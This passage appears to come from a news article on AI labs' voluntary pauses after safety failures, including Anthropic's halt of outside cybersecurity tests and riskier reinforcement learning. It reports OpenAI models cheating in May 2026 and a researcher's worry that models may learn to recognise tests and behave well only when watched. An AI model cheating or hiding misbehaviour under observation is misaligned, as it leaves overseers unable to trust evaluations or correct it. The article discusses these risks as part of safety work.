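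Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It kept developing new models, including the three unreleased ones it finished training between July and October.

These failures led to costly changes, but the pauses were voluntary, most of those with a stated length lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Barak has always allowed for a bad outcome, and wrote in 2025 that humanity would have many chances to get AI safety right and could still miss them all.

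Several people in the thread feared that warning signs could be missed in a less obvious way. One, who had worked with Barak on a study of scheming, expects observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero as models get better at recognising tests and companies train directly against whatever they catch. That would look like progress, but if OpenAI's next models pass every test, the new training may have removed the tendency to cheat, or the models may have learned to recognise when they are being watched. Researchers would need to know what caused the behaviour of May 2026 to tell which explanation is right.
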